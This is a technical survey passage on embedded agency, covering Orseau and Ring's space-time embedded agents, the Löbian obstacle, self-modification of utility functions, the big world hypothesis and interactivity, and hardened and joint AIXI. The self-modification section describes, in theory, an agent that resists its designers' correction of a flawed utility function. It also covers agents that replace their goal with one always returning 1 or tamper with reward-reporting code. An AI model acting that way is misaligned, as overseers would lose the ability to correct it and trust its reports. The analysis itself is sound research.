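The designer should use four eaters if they fit in the square. None of these patterns contains a description of the goal, since the utility function is part of the definition of V and need not appear in the agent. If many gliders came from unpredictable directions, fixed guards might fail, and the best pattern might have to detect threats and learn from them. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) studies agents that a computationally universal environment simulates in this way.

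The agent also doesn't have to stay in its square. The heart could drift across the grid, or πₜ could stand for the whole grid from the second step onwards. The utility could then be the number of live cells in the whole grid, a goal defined without rewards or observations.

### Does the model assume too much or too little?

Soares objects that the designer has to supply ρ, which already describes the designer's beliefs about the world. The model therefore does little to explain naturalized induction, the problem of how an embedded learner should form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring admit they "greatly lack insight into ρ". They suggest using a universal prior adjusted for human knowledge, but this prior would describe the designer's beliefs rather than the agent's. The agent gets only its initial bits, and the equation does not specify how it should learn.

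The model does answer one of Soares's other questions, but only for the designer. It specifies what would have happened if the designer had written different bits, because ρ gives the consequences of every initial state. An agent that is already running cannot use this answer to decide what to do, since its next state follows from the current one. The equation also leaves out the computation needed to compare all the initial states, of which there are 2^10,000 for a square of 100 by 100 cells. Halpern and Pass's framework has the same omission.

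Wyeth and Hutter make nearly the opposite criticism. The model seems to them to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. In his MIRI interview, Orseau acknowledged that the model is general enough to describe a stone, but replied that an artificial agent could split itself across many computers and robots, which would make it hard to identify as a single thing with inputs and outputs. He also said that people who find the model too difficult to work with should blame the real world, not the framework.

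In his reply he defends the model as realistic, but Wyeth and Hutter question whether it is useful. Theorists can prove that AIXI's predictions converge, and they can describe when it stops exploring. They can derive few such results from the final equation until someone specifies ρ and u. In the Game of Life example, the best agent is four motionless guards around a block, which few people would call intelligent. A universal prior would favor more flexible agents, but nobody has shown what those agents would be like.

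Orseau says the standard model is fairly safe to use if nothing can damage or alter the part of the agent that computes. Such an agent can still predict that a falling anvil would crush its sensors and limbs.

### Trusting a successor

A space-time-embedded agent changes its environment whenever it computes, so to predict the consequences of its actions it must also predict its own computation. Orseau and Ring do not have to solve this problem because they rank initial programs by value. The highest-ranked program handles this self-reference as well as is worthwhile in its world, but the definition does not explain how.

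*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines what such a program would have to do. AIXI assumes that its future versions will maximize expected reward, but an agent in Orseau and Ring's model has to treat its future versions as part of the environment and find reasons to expect them to behave well.

Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent with a safe fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a component called the suggester that proposes other actions. The agent does not fully trust the suggester, so it accepts a proposal only with a formal proof that the expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. Suppose the proposal is to install a successor with the same design. The agent could try to justify it as follows:

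1. The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the current one.
2. The successor departs from its fallback only when it has a proof that the other action is at least as good.
3. Whatever the successor can prove is true.
4. The successor will therefore do at least as well as the current fallback.

The third step fails if both agents use the same formal theory. The agent would have to prove that its own theory never proves anything false, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent, sufficiently strong theory. An agent that reasons in standard set theory therefore cannot use this argument to approve even an obviously safe rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem, which is also behind the five-and-ten problem.

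Adding the third step as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent, and the agent can then justify terrible decisions. In the procrastination paradox, for example, an agent wants to press a button at some point but does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, then on the next turn it will either press the button or have proved that waiting longer still leads to a press. Either way, the button eventually gets pressed, so the agent waits. The same reasoning applies on every later turn, so it never presses the button. An agent that cannot trust its successor's proofs cannot make this argument, so it presses the button immediately.

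One partial solution uses a series of theories in which each can prove that the one below it is reliable. An agent that starts with the seventh theory can approve a successor that uses the sixth, but after seven rewrites it runs out of theories. A more promising solution uses an infinite series in which each theory can prove that the next is reliable for a restricted class of statements. If the environment is computable, this class includes claims such as "the AI does not destroy the world before step n" for every n. The agent can then approve any number of rewrites. If rewards and discounts are also computable, the approach covers comparisons of discounted sums too.

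Few practical systems would reason about the physical world by formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares expect similar problems in other systems, because a version of the procrastination paradox also affects a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

### When an agent would rewrite itself

A self-modifying agent also has to decide which goals its successor should have. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice in a simpler setting, where the environment cannot alter the agent. Each action includes an ordinary move and a choice of the agent's next policy or utility function. The paper compares three agents that evaluate the future differently.

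In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 0.5 per step if it keeps playing properly, and would lose every game after the change. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the discounted totals are:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge later steps | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it |
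|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | The current one | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it will have then | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent does not realize that changing its goal will affect its play, so it is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it sees that its successor would otherwise play badly.

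Everitt and colleagues prove the general result behind each row. For the realistic agent, they show that if its initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under the original utility function, at least in the situations that arise. Unlike Hibbard's earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions*, the theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

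The theorem assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its percepts depend directly on its modifications. An environment that can read the agent's code violates this assumption. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an environment that offers an agent an extremely high reward for modifying itself so that it can only take a default action. A utility maximizer accepts, and if it has misjudged the offer, it cannot recover. But some modifications of this kind are sensible, such as adding the commitment that Soares's cargo game requires.

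Keeping the original goal can also be harmful. A realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly written utility function. It may also stop itself from exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports its wins, because that changes its percepts but not its utility function.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the guarantee also depends on perfect optimization. Their agent may choose any action whose value is within ε of the best. After t steps, it can have lost as much as

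min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor and the second term is the most value any agent could have. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to about 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45. By step 67, it reaches the maximum of 10. The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. A successor that will lose 1 unit of value at step 45 costs only about 0.01 from the point of view of step 1, so the agent may accept it.

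Errors in the agent's knowledge do not accumulate in this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2 · 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect optimizer deteriorates exponentially.

Their agent is still separate from its environment and modifies itself through special actions. Tětek and colleagues point out that self-modification may be impossible to define for an embedded agent, because the thing being modified has no clear boundary. Orseau and Ring's final equation represents both a program editing its own code and a technician editing that code only as a change from πₜ to πₜ₊₁.

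## An agent simulated inside a universal computer

In Orseau and Ring's final equation, the environment runs the agent, but the equation doesn't specify what the environment is like or what the agent should value. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Alex Lewandowski and colleagues propose answers to both questions. Their environment is a grid of simple cells that together can carry out any computation, and their agent is a finite machine made of some of those cells. Its objective, which they call interactivity, replaces reward. Their work belongs to continual learning, the study of agents that keep learning for as long as they run.

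### The big world hypothesis

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis, which holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Javed presented an early version in a talk summarized in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023). He recommended algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning, because such a small agent cannot represent the best policy even with unlimited data. For example, a cleaning robot that can store the layout of only one floor has to relearn the layout whenever it changes floors, so the building seems to keep changing even if nobody moves the furniture. AIXI avoids this problem because it has unlimited computing power.

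One way to formalize the hypothesis is to limit the agent directly. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) allow the agent's memory to hold at most c units of information about its history. They then set two conditions for a simulated world that would test continual learning properly. First, extra capacity should always reduce the lowest possible prediction error, for instance by cutting it to a tenth whenever capacity grows tenfold. Second, the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning.

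Their example is Rule 110, a row of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbors. The simulated row had 32 cells. A neural network received the values of 16 cells and predicted their values up to 16 steps ahead, by which time the hidden cells could have influenced all the visible ones. For the longer predictions, doubling the network's size roughly halved its error.

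Lewandowski and colleagues now argue against limits set by hand. Such limits can be arbitrary, and a limit on information is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases. Even the Rule 110 experiment used the network's depth and width as stand-ins for c. A fixed limit also prevents researchers from improving an agent by making it larger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. Lewandowski and colleagues would rather the limit follow from the agent's place in the world.

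### A world made of cells

A universal-local environment has infinitely many cells, each of which contains one of a finite set of symbols. Only finitely many cells are non-blank at any time, and a fixed rule turns each state of the grid into the next. The rule must have two properties:

- Computational universality: with a suitable starting pattern, the grid can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.
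- Uniform locality: each cell's next symbol depends only on a finite neighborhood, and every cell follows the same local rule.

Conway's Game of Life is both universal and local, and enthusiasts have built a universal Turing machine out of its cells. Lewandowski and colleagues use the game only to show that universal-local environments exist, and do not suggest programming an agent in it.

Because the rule is local, influence travels at a limited speed. To predict one cell one step ahead, an observer needs to know that cell and its 8 neighbors. To predict it two steps ahead, the observer needs to know the cell and the 24 cells around it. For a square of 100 by 100 cells, the observer needs to know the square and 404 surrounding cells for one step, or 4,400 for ten. Lewandowski and colleagues call these surrounding cells the boundary.

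### When part of the grid counts as an agent

The agent, an embedded automaton, occupies three finite sets of cells: inputs X, outputs Y and internal cells Θ. An output function π determines the outputs from the inputs and the internal state, and an update function u determines the next internal state. In a learning program, the internal state would include the program's parameters, and u would be its learning rule. The grid may need several steps to simulate one turn of the automaton, so k denotes the number of grid steps per turn.

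The condition that makes this automaton an agent in the usual sense is

bᵏ(Θ) = X,

where bᵏ(Θ) is the boundary of the internal cells for k steps. In other words, any outside cell that could affect the agent's internal state during a turn has to count as an input. If the internal cells form a square of 100 by 100 and a turn lasts ten steps, the inputs are the 4,400 cells around it. If the theorist left some of them out, a glider could pass through the gap and change the agent's memory without the agent having observed anything.

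Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a common model in reinforcement learning. In a POMDP, the environment's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action, and the agent's observations may reveal only part of the state. Here the state is the whole grid, the observation is the contents of the input cells, and the action is the contents of the output cells.

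The theorem recovers the actions, observations and policies of the standard model from a world that contains only cells. Several of that model's other assumptions no longer apply. The agent computes inside the environment, which keeps changing during the computation. Its inputs need not include a reward. It has no built-in prior over possible worlds, so the true world does not have to be among its hypotheses.

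The condition restricts what can flow into the agent but not what can flow out. In the proof, the state of the decision process also includes the agent's own cells, so the environment can respond to the agent's internal activity as well as its outputs. The Heating Up game needs this, but it also makes the equivalence weaker than it sounds. In an ordinary POMDP, a theorist can replace one policy with another without changing the environment, whereas here a different policy usually means different internal cells and therefore a different state of the environment.

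The model can also represent damage to the agent, but the function u treats it as an ordinary update in response to an observation, because a glider that destroys the agent's memory has to come in through the input cells. The set of internal cells is fixed, so the agent cannot move across the grid or take over more memory, whereas Orseau and Ring's agent can.

### Limits that come from being inside

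An automaton with ten internal cells, each live or dead, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 internal states. If its inputs stay the same, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 turns, and from then on it repeats itself. A larger automaton can do more, but it is still finite, while its world can run any program. It usually also works more coarsely and slowly than its world, because building it takes many of the world's cells and simulating each of its turns takes several of the world's steps. Demski and Garrabrant make the related point that an agent's exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would be as big as the whole agent.

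Some goals, however, can be achieved by an agent much smaller than its environment. In the Game of Life example with a heart and four eaters, the pattern protects the heart perfectly without learning anything, even though the grid around it is infinite. The big world hypothesis matters only if the agent's objective always demands more capacity than the agent has.

### Interactivity

Interactivity compares how complex the agent's future behavior is with and without knowledge of its past. Behavior here means the sequence of inputs and outputs, b₀b₁b₂…, where bₜ is the pair of input and output at turn t. K(x given y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts when it has y to work from, with the environment itself as the reference machine. For the next T turns, interactivity is

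I = K(bₜ…bₜ₊T₋₁) − K(bₜ…bₜ₊T₋₁ given b₀…bₜ₋₁).

The rough figures below show what this rewards over the next 1,000 bits of behavior. A program of about 20 bits stands for any very short program.

| Behavior | Shortest program without the past | Shortest program with the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Tosses of a fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Repeats 1,000 random bits from its past | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

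A high score requires behavior that is complex but predictable from past experience. Simple behavior scores low because there is little to predict, as does random behavior, because the past does not help predict it. Lewandowski and colleagues propose an "interactivity thesis", which holds that this quantity measures an agent's capability for continually adaptive behavior. They call it a thesis because they regard it as speculative and philosophical.

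The last row of the table is a problem for the thesis, because a music box that plays the same long, random tune forever would get that score without ever adapting to anything.

### How capacity limits interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an automaton with capacity C can achieve is between αC and C, apart from constants, where α is a fraction below 1. With a capacity of 1,000 bits and α = 0.1, the maximum would be between 100 and 1,000 bits.

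The argument for the upper limit has two steps:

1. Interactivity is a difference between two complexities. The one subtracted cannot be negative, so interactivity is at most the complexity of the future behavior without the past.
2. A program can print the behavior by running a description of the automaton. The behavior is therefore at most as complex as the automaton, plus a constant.

The lower limit comes from an automaton that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to simulate a smaller automaton. It goes through all possible futures of T turns and chooses the next output that leads to the best one. This search is extremely slow, but a small enough α makes it possible, and the automaton's interactivity grows in proportion to its capacity.

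The second step of the argument for the upper limit seems to need a further assumption, because behavior includes inputs, which the automaton may not generate. Suppose the world repeatedly sends a tiny automaton the same random 10,000-bit message. The future inputs are complex on their own but easy to predict from the past, so over one full repetition the interactivity is about 10,000 bits, however small the automaton is. The limit then holds only if the constant is large enough to cover the complexity of the message. The argument is more convincing for an agent that produces all its own inputs.

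### Estimating interactivity from prediction errors

No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so an agent that seeks interactivity has to estimate it. Lewandowski and colleagues give the agent a predictor v with adjustable parameters θ. It forecasts the agent's future observations and actions as a discounted sum. They then replace program length with the predictor's squared error. The error at each step is

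δ(θ) = bₜ₊₁ + γ v(bₜ₊₁; θ) − v(bₜ; θ),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent imagines its next few steps and measures the errors of two copies of the predictor. One copy stays frozen, and the other learns along the way. The estimated interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's.

For example, suppose an agent with this objective can choose 1 or −1 as each action, and γ is 0, so v only has to forecast the next action. The predictor multiplies the last action by a weight that starts at 1, so it expects every action to repeat. After each step, the learning copy changes its weight by half the error times the previous action. The last action was 1, and the agent now plans to alternate.

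| Next action | Frozen forecast | Squared error | Learning forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 12 | | 5.25 |

The estimate is 12 − 5.25 = 6.75. But if the agent keeps alternating, the weight approaches −1, both copies forecast perfectly and the estimate falls to 0. The agent then has to do something else, such as repeating the same action, which brings the estimate back to 6.75 because the predictor now predicts alternation.

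This estimate rewards behavior that the predictor has yet to learn, whereas the exact quantity in the original definition rewards behavior that the past explains. Once the predictor has learned the music box's tune, the estimate is 0.

### Why an agent should not stop learning

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal with respect to the estimated quantity. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical, so the difference between their errors is exactly 0. If only the policy stops changing, the predictor may eventually learn the fixed rule that the agent's behavior follows, and the estimate then also falls towards 0.

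They make a similar claim about automata, defining an agent that has stopped learning as one whose internal state no longer changes. Such an agent can only look up a fixed output for each input, which greatly reduces the complexity of what it can do. By this definition the music box has not stopped learning, because its position in the tune is an internal state that keeps changing. For automata, then, the argument shows only that an agent needs working memory, which is a weaker requirement than continued learning.

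The result and the limit on capacity together satisfy Kumar and colleagues' two conditions for a big world. However, the need to keep learning comes more from the objective than from the size of the world. The estimate is defined as the improvement that learning brings, so an agent that does not learn scores 0 in a world of any size.

### The experiments

The experiments need no external environment at all. The agent observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and a policy network turns it into the next action. A final step rescales the numbers so that they cannot grow without limit. The predictor is linear, which means that it multiplies the action by a single matrix. At each time step:

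1. The policy produces an imagined sequence of ten actions.
2. The program measures the errors of a frozen and a learning copy of the predictor along this sequence.
3. It adjusts the policy slightly to increase the difference, taking into account how the predictor would learn.
4. The agent takes one real action, and the predictor learns from it.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network with up to four layers. In a deep linear network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. A deep nonlinear network also applies ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, between layers. Most modern networks include some nonlinear function like this, because several linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer could.

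The nonlinear policy's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear policy sustained its interactivity, and its actions resembled a wave that kept changing shape. A fixed linear predictor could follow the wave briefly, but only a learning one could continue to follow it. Widening the linear network raised its interactivity slightly, and deepening it raised it a great deal. The results are curves with error bands, with no significance test for the comparison.

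Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse to loss of plasticity, in which a network that trains for a long time on changing data gradually becomes unable to learn. Earlier work had found that linear networks avoid this. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that unstable training could also be the cause. To adjust the policy, the program traces the effect of each parameter through ten imagined steps of up to four layers each, and tracing through as many as 40 layers can make training unstable. The linear predictor may also have favored the linear policy, whose behavior is easier for it to learn.

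The finding about depth does not quite test the theorem, which concerns how much an agent can store and compute. Extra layers do not let a linear network compute anything new, but according to Lewandowski and colleagues, they let it change its function faster. The experiment therefore suggests that faster adaptation brings more interactivity.

### Is interactivity a goal about the world?

Interactivity depends only on the agent's inputs and outputs, so two worlds that produce the same sequence give the agent the same score, even if they differ in other ways. Like reward, it does not measure the state of the world itself. It is not a useful objective for a robot meant to keep a room tidy, because a robot that succeeds behaves predictably and soon has nothing left to learn.

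An agent could also pursue interactivity inside a delusion box. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it can learn nothing from output it programmed itself. The agent in the experiments receives only its own output, yet it can score well indefinitely because its policy can keep choosing actions that its much simpler predictor doesn't expect. In the example with two actions, the agent could forever switch between alternating the actions and repeating one, learning each pattern and forgetting it again.

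Lewandowski and colleagues contrast interactivity with curiosity, which rewards an agent for improving its model of the world, and with empowerment, which rewards it for having influence over future states. They do not present interactivity as a way to understand or control the environment. They suggest using it to test whether a learning algorithm can keep adapting, or to supplement an ordinary reward to encourage exploration. They also speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behavior of equal or lower interactivity, including the behavior that earns the most reward. If so, interactivity would measure an ability useful for many goals, but the goals would have to come from elsewhere.

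### Work from 2026

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the big world hypothesis to argue that an agent has to keep updating its understanding and skills through interaction, because the world exceeds what the agent can represent. Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed apply the hypothesis to simulators as well as agents in a Sequoia Capital interview about their new company, Oak Lab.

*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes rewarding an agent for improving its predictions of observations, an objective that resembles interactivity. But it also explicitly penalizes the agent for using computation and memory, the kind of hand-set constraint that Lewandowski and colleagues wanted to avoid. The penalties help with problems like the Heating Up game, because the agent can weigh the benefits of thinking against the penalty for it. Interactivity has no such penalty, except that capacity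 used for one computation is not available for another.

A result from August 2026 qualifies the idea that a big world must overwhelm a small agent. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) lists universal-local environments among the settings that treat agent and environment as one system. It distinguishes a model of how the environment would respond to any actions from a model of what a particular agent and environment actually do together.

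In their example, the environment has a hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit at random, action 1 leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading of it. Suppose readings are right 80% of the time. After a reset and one reading of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.8. If the agent leaves the bit alone and keeps reading 1, the probability rises to 0.94, then 0.985, and keeps rising without reaching 1. A model that covers all possible actions therefore needs infinitely many states.

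Baltieri and colleagues then connect the environment to a simple controller that never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row. Only a few of these probabilities can now occur, and five states are enough to predict everything the controller will do and observe. An agent may therefore be able to predict its own experience exactly even though a full model of its environment would be infinite. But the small model helps little in choosing a different policy, because it doesn't predict the results of actions that the controller never takes.

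## Predicting one's own actions with the universal prior: joint AIXI

AIXI predicts its percepts but not its actions, which its hypotheses take as inputs. The most direct way to make AIXI part of its world is to have it predict both, as a single sequence that follows a single set of laws. One reason for this change is the anvil problem.

### The anvil problem

*Anvil Problem*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. He expects both AIXI and its time-limited version to "drop an anvil on their own heads" sooner or later, out of curiosity, because neither can conceive of an outside event changing how it computes. AIXI's action rule takes a maximum at every future step, so AIXI plans as though it will always choose the best available action, whatever has happened to its computer.

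*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example that Samuel Alexander suggested. A robot cleans up the site of a nuclear accident, where the radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. Suppose that working properly in such a room gives a reward of 1, misbehaving gives 0 and staying outside gives 0.5. If the radiation makes the robot misbehave nine times in ten, entering gives 0.1 on average, less than staying outside. But if AIXI controls the robot, it learns from misbehaving only that misbehaving gives 0. It plans to behave properly next time, so it expects a reward of 1 and goes back in.

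Wyeth thinks this is a better test than the Heating Up game. AIXItl does not control which computations run on its hardware, but an approximation of AIXI that did could learn how those computations affect the temperature.

### Recalculating past choices

The definition of AIXI specifies what it does after histories that it could have produced itself. If the history contains an action that AIXI would not have chosen, theorists have to decide how it should continue. They usually have it accept the recorded action and plan from there.

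Wyeth and Hutter devised an alternative, now called hardened AIXI, which ignores the recorded actions. At each step:

1. It works out, from the percepts alone, which action it would have chosen at every earlier step.
2. It combines these actions with the real percepts to form a new history.
3. It chooses its next action as AIXI would after that history.

If the robot's camera shows its arms, the new history contains a decision to work properly, followed by an image of the arms doing something else. The agent can explain this as a fact about the room. It learns that deciding to work there usually ends in misbehavior, values the room at about 0.1, and stays out.

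This reasoning can be stated formally. Let f be a rule that sometimes replaces the agent's actions. Hardened AIXI, with f interfering, receives any given percepts with the same probability as an ordinary AIXI in an environment that has f built in. If f is computable, AIXI's hypotheses include that environment.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, an imagined defender proposes teaching AIXI about its hardware through barely safe modifications, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that its right arm slows down. Hardened AIXI could learn that tampering with its computer spoils its actions, and infer from simple physical laws that a falling anvil would spoil them permanently. This argument is informal, and it relies on engineers making these modifications before the agent can seriously harm itself. The agent also comes to believe only that something interferes with its choices before they affect the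 world, never that its computer produces them.

### Histories and environments

Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter study in their paper on embeddedness failures, treats its own actions as data. Its definition depends on the difference between an environment, which gives the probability of percepts given the actions, and a history distribution, which gives the joint probability of actions and percepts.

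In their simplest example, the agent sends 0 or 1 and receives the same number back as its reward. The table compares this environment with the distribution over histories when the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin.

| Action, then percept | Environment: probability of the percept given the action | History distribution: probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 |
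| 1, then 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, then 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The environment's column adds up to 2 because an environment doesn't assign probabilities to actions. Multiplying it by a policy gives a probability distribution over histories. Dividing the probability of the action and percept together by the probability of the action recovers the environment, here 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1.

AIXI's prior is a weighted average of environments. Joint AIXI instead applies Solomonoff's original prior ξ to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and obtains its beliefs about percepts by division:

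J(e given h and a) = ξ(hae)/ξ(ha).

It then plans with J as AIXI plans with its own prior. Wyeth and Hutter remark that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail.

Joint AIXI can always do this division because ξ gives every finite history a positive probability. In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, the agent divides zero by zero when it is certain of its own choice. Joint AIXI could still become almost certain of its choice, and Wyeth regards the effect of the tiny probabilities this leaves for other actions as an open question for agents of this kind.

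### Actions as evidence

Every hypothesis in ξ predicts actions as well as percepts, so an action changes the weights of the hypotheses. When joint AIXI considers an action, it updates the weights as if it had already taken that action. This matters in a problem from *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015), in which a parasite makes its hosts ill and also attracts them to cats, and an agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten.

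Suppose petting the kitten has utility 1 and having the parasite has utility −10. The agent is equally likely to be infected or healthy. It would pet the kitten with probability 0.8 if infected and 0.2 if healthy. By Bayes' rule, petting raises the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.8, and refusing lowers it to 0.2.

| Decision theory | Value of petting | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 1 − 0.8 · 10 = −7 | −0.2 · 10 = −2 |
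| Causal | 1 − 0.5 · 10 = −4 | −0.5 · 10 = −5 |

Both theories choose the action with the highest expected utility. They differ in the probability they give to a hidden state s, here the infection:

- Evidential decision theory uses P(s given a), the probability of the state given the action under consideration.
- Causal decision theory uses P(s), because the action does not cause the state.

The evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten, although refusing cannot cure an infection. Joint AIXI reasons in the same way, treating its own action as evidence about which of its hypotheses is true. Standard AIXI's hypotheses do not predict its actions, so considering an action does not change their weights.

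Evidential reasoning does better in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff under evidential decision theory is $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both. An agent using causal decision theory always takes both, because the contents are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility an agent gets by following it. Each theory does worse on one of the two problems, and they conclude that neither is the final answer.

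Joint AIXI's evidential reasoning comes from hypotheses in which the agent and the environment depend on each other. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a prior whose hypotheses each pair a policy with an environment, weighted so that the two are independent. An action then gives no evidence about the environment, and the division recovers AIXI's beliefs up to a constant factor.

An agent that reasons evidentially over several steps can treat either its whole future policy or only its next action as evidence. In a longer version of the kitten problem, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that treats its whole policy as evidence knows that it would refuse a kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that treats only its next action as evidence sees the doctor. Joint AIXI reasons in this second way, and Wyeth and Hutter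 call its decision rule "somewhat short-sighted".

The rule also takes a maximum at every future step. Joint AIXI may predict that it will misbehave in the irradiated room, but it doesn't use this prediction when it plans, so it still goes in. Wyeth prefers an agent that chooses only its next action and predicts the later ones. Such an agent can learn to stay out, but it may not trust itself enough. In one of his examples, the agent can stay on its island or jump into the sea, where it could swim to a better island or let itself drown. Staying is worth 0.5, reaching the better island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. An agent that thinks it would probably let itself drown never jumps, so it never discovers that it would have swum.

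### An environment it can fail to learn

Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies to sequences that a computable process generates. Joint AIXI chooses its actions using ξ, which no program can compute, so its hypotheses may not include the process that generates its history, even in a very simple environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes the same criticism.

ξ can fail to learn to predict the percepts even when they follow a simple rule given the actions. If the environment copies each action, the history is a string such as 00 11 11 00, in which every second bit repeats the one before. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that for some strings of this form, ξ's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1.

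The failure comes from the probability that ξ reserves for the sequence ending. The proof first builds a string that ξ expects to end:

1. Choose a number n, say 20, and start with an empty string.
2. Approximate ξ from below until one of the two possible longer strings has a probability above 2⁻²⁰. Then add the other bit.
3. Repeat this step. Each round uses up at least 2⁻²⁰ of the probability, so the string eventually stops growing. At that point, its two continuations have a combined probability of at most 2⁻¹⁹.
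4. The string itself is much more probable, because a short program can rebuild it from the number n. Describing 20 takes about 9 bits, so the string has a probability of roughly 2⁻⁹, ignoring constants.

Therefore, only about a thousandth of the string's probability goes to its continuations, and the rest goes to programs that print the string and then stop. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings for larger and larger n and write every bit twice. On the resulting sequence, ξ's probability for the repeated bit stays above some positive constant but repeatedly falls short of 1.

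Wyeth and Hutter apply this result to joint AIXI. For some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the entire sequence of copied percepts falls to 0. If the probability of the correct percept dropped to 0.9 at 100 steps, for instance, those steps alone would reduce the probability of the sequence to about 0.00003. AIXI, by contrast, gives the copying environment a fixed weight from the start. If that weight is 1/1,000, the probability AIXI gives to the copied percepts never falls below 1/1,000, however long the sequence.

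Joint AIXI's belief J therefore does not dominate AIXI's. One belief dominates another if the probability it assigns is always at least some fixed fraction of the probability the other assigns. Many convergence proofs rely on this property. Wyeth and Hutter expect that AIXI's belief does not dominate J either, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve predictions, but they have not proved it.

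The failure may have limited practical effect. If missing probability counts as an ending with no further reward, joint AIXI would underestimate its future reward in these cases, but it would not come to expect the wrong percept. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, think that the failure occurs for some universal priors but not for all.

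Wyeth and Hutter briefly consider converting each history distribution into an environment before averaging rather than after. The resulting belief dominates both J and AIXI's belief. It includes evidential hypotheses but updates their weights based only on how well they predict percepts.

### What normalization repairs

Solomonoff corrected for missing probability by rescaling the remaining predictions. If ξ gives the copied bit a probability of 0.3 and the other bit 0.001, the rescaled probability of the copied bit is 0.3/0.301, or about 0.997.

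Lattimore and colleagues proved that the rescaled predictions converge to the truth on all bits that a computable rule determines, even if the other bits are unpredictable. Their proof cuts off each program's output where it first violates the rule. Programs that violate the rule then behave like programs that print a finite string and halt, and the share of the probability held by such programs shrinks to zero along any infinite sequence. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that a normalized joint AIXI learns every deterministic, computable environment, whatever actions occur, as long as the interaction never ends.

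The claim about shrinking shares rested on an unpublished proof, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version. In November 2026 they published another proof of convergence, for a slightly narrower class of rules, with bounds on how fast the errors shrink. For a computable sequence, the total error is at most about 0.7 times the length in bits of the shortest program for it, plus a constant. But when only every second bit follows a rule, the total error can be infinite, even for the copying rule. The errors might shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity although their squares add up to about 1.64.

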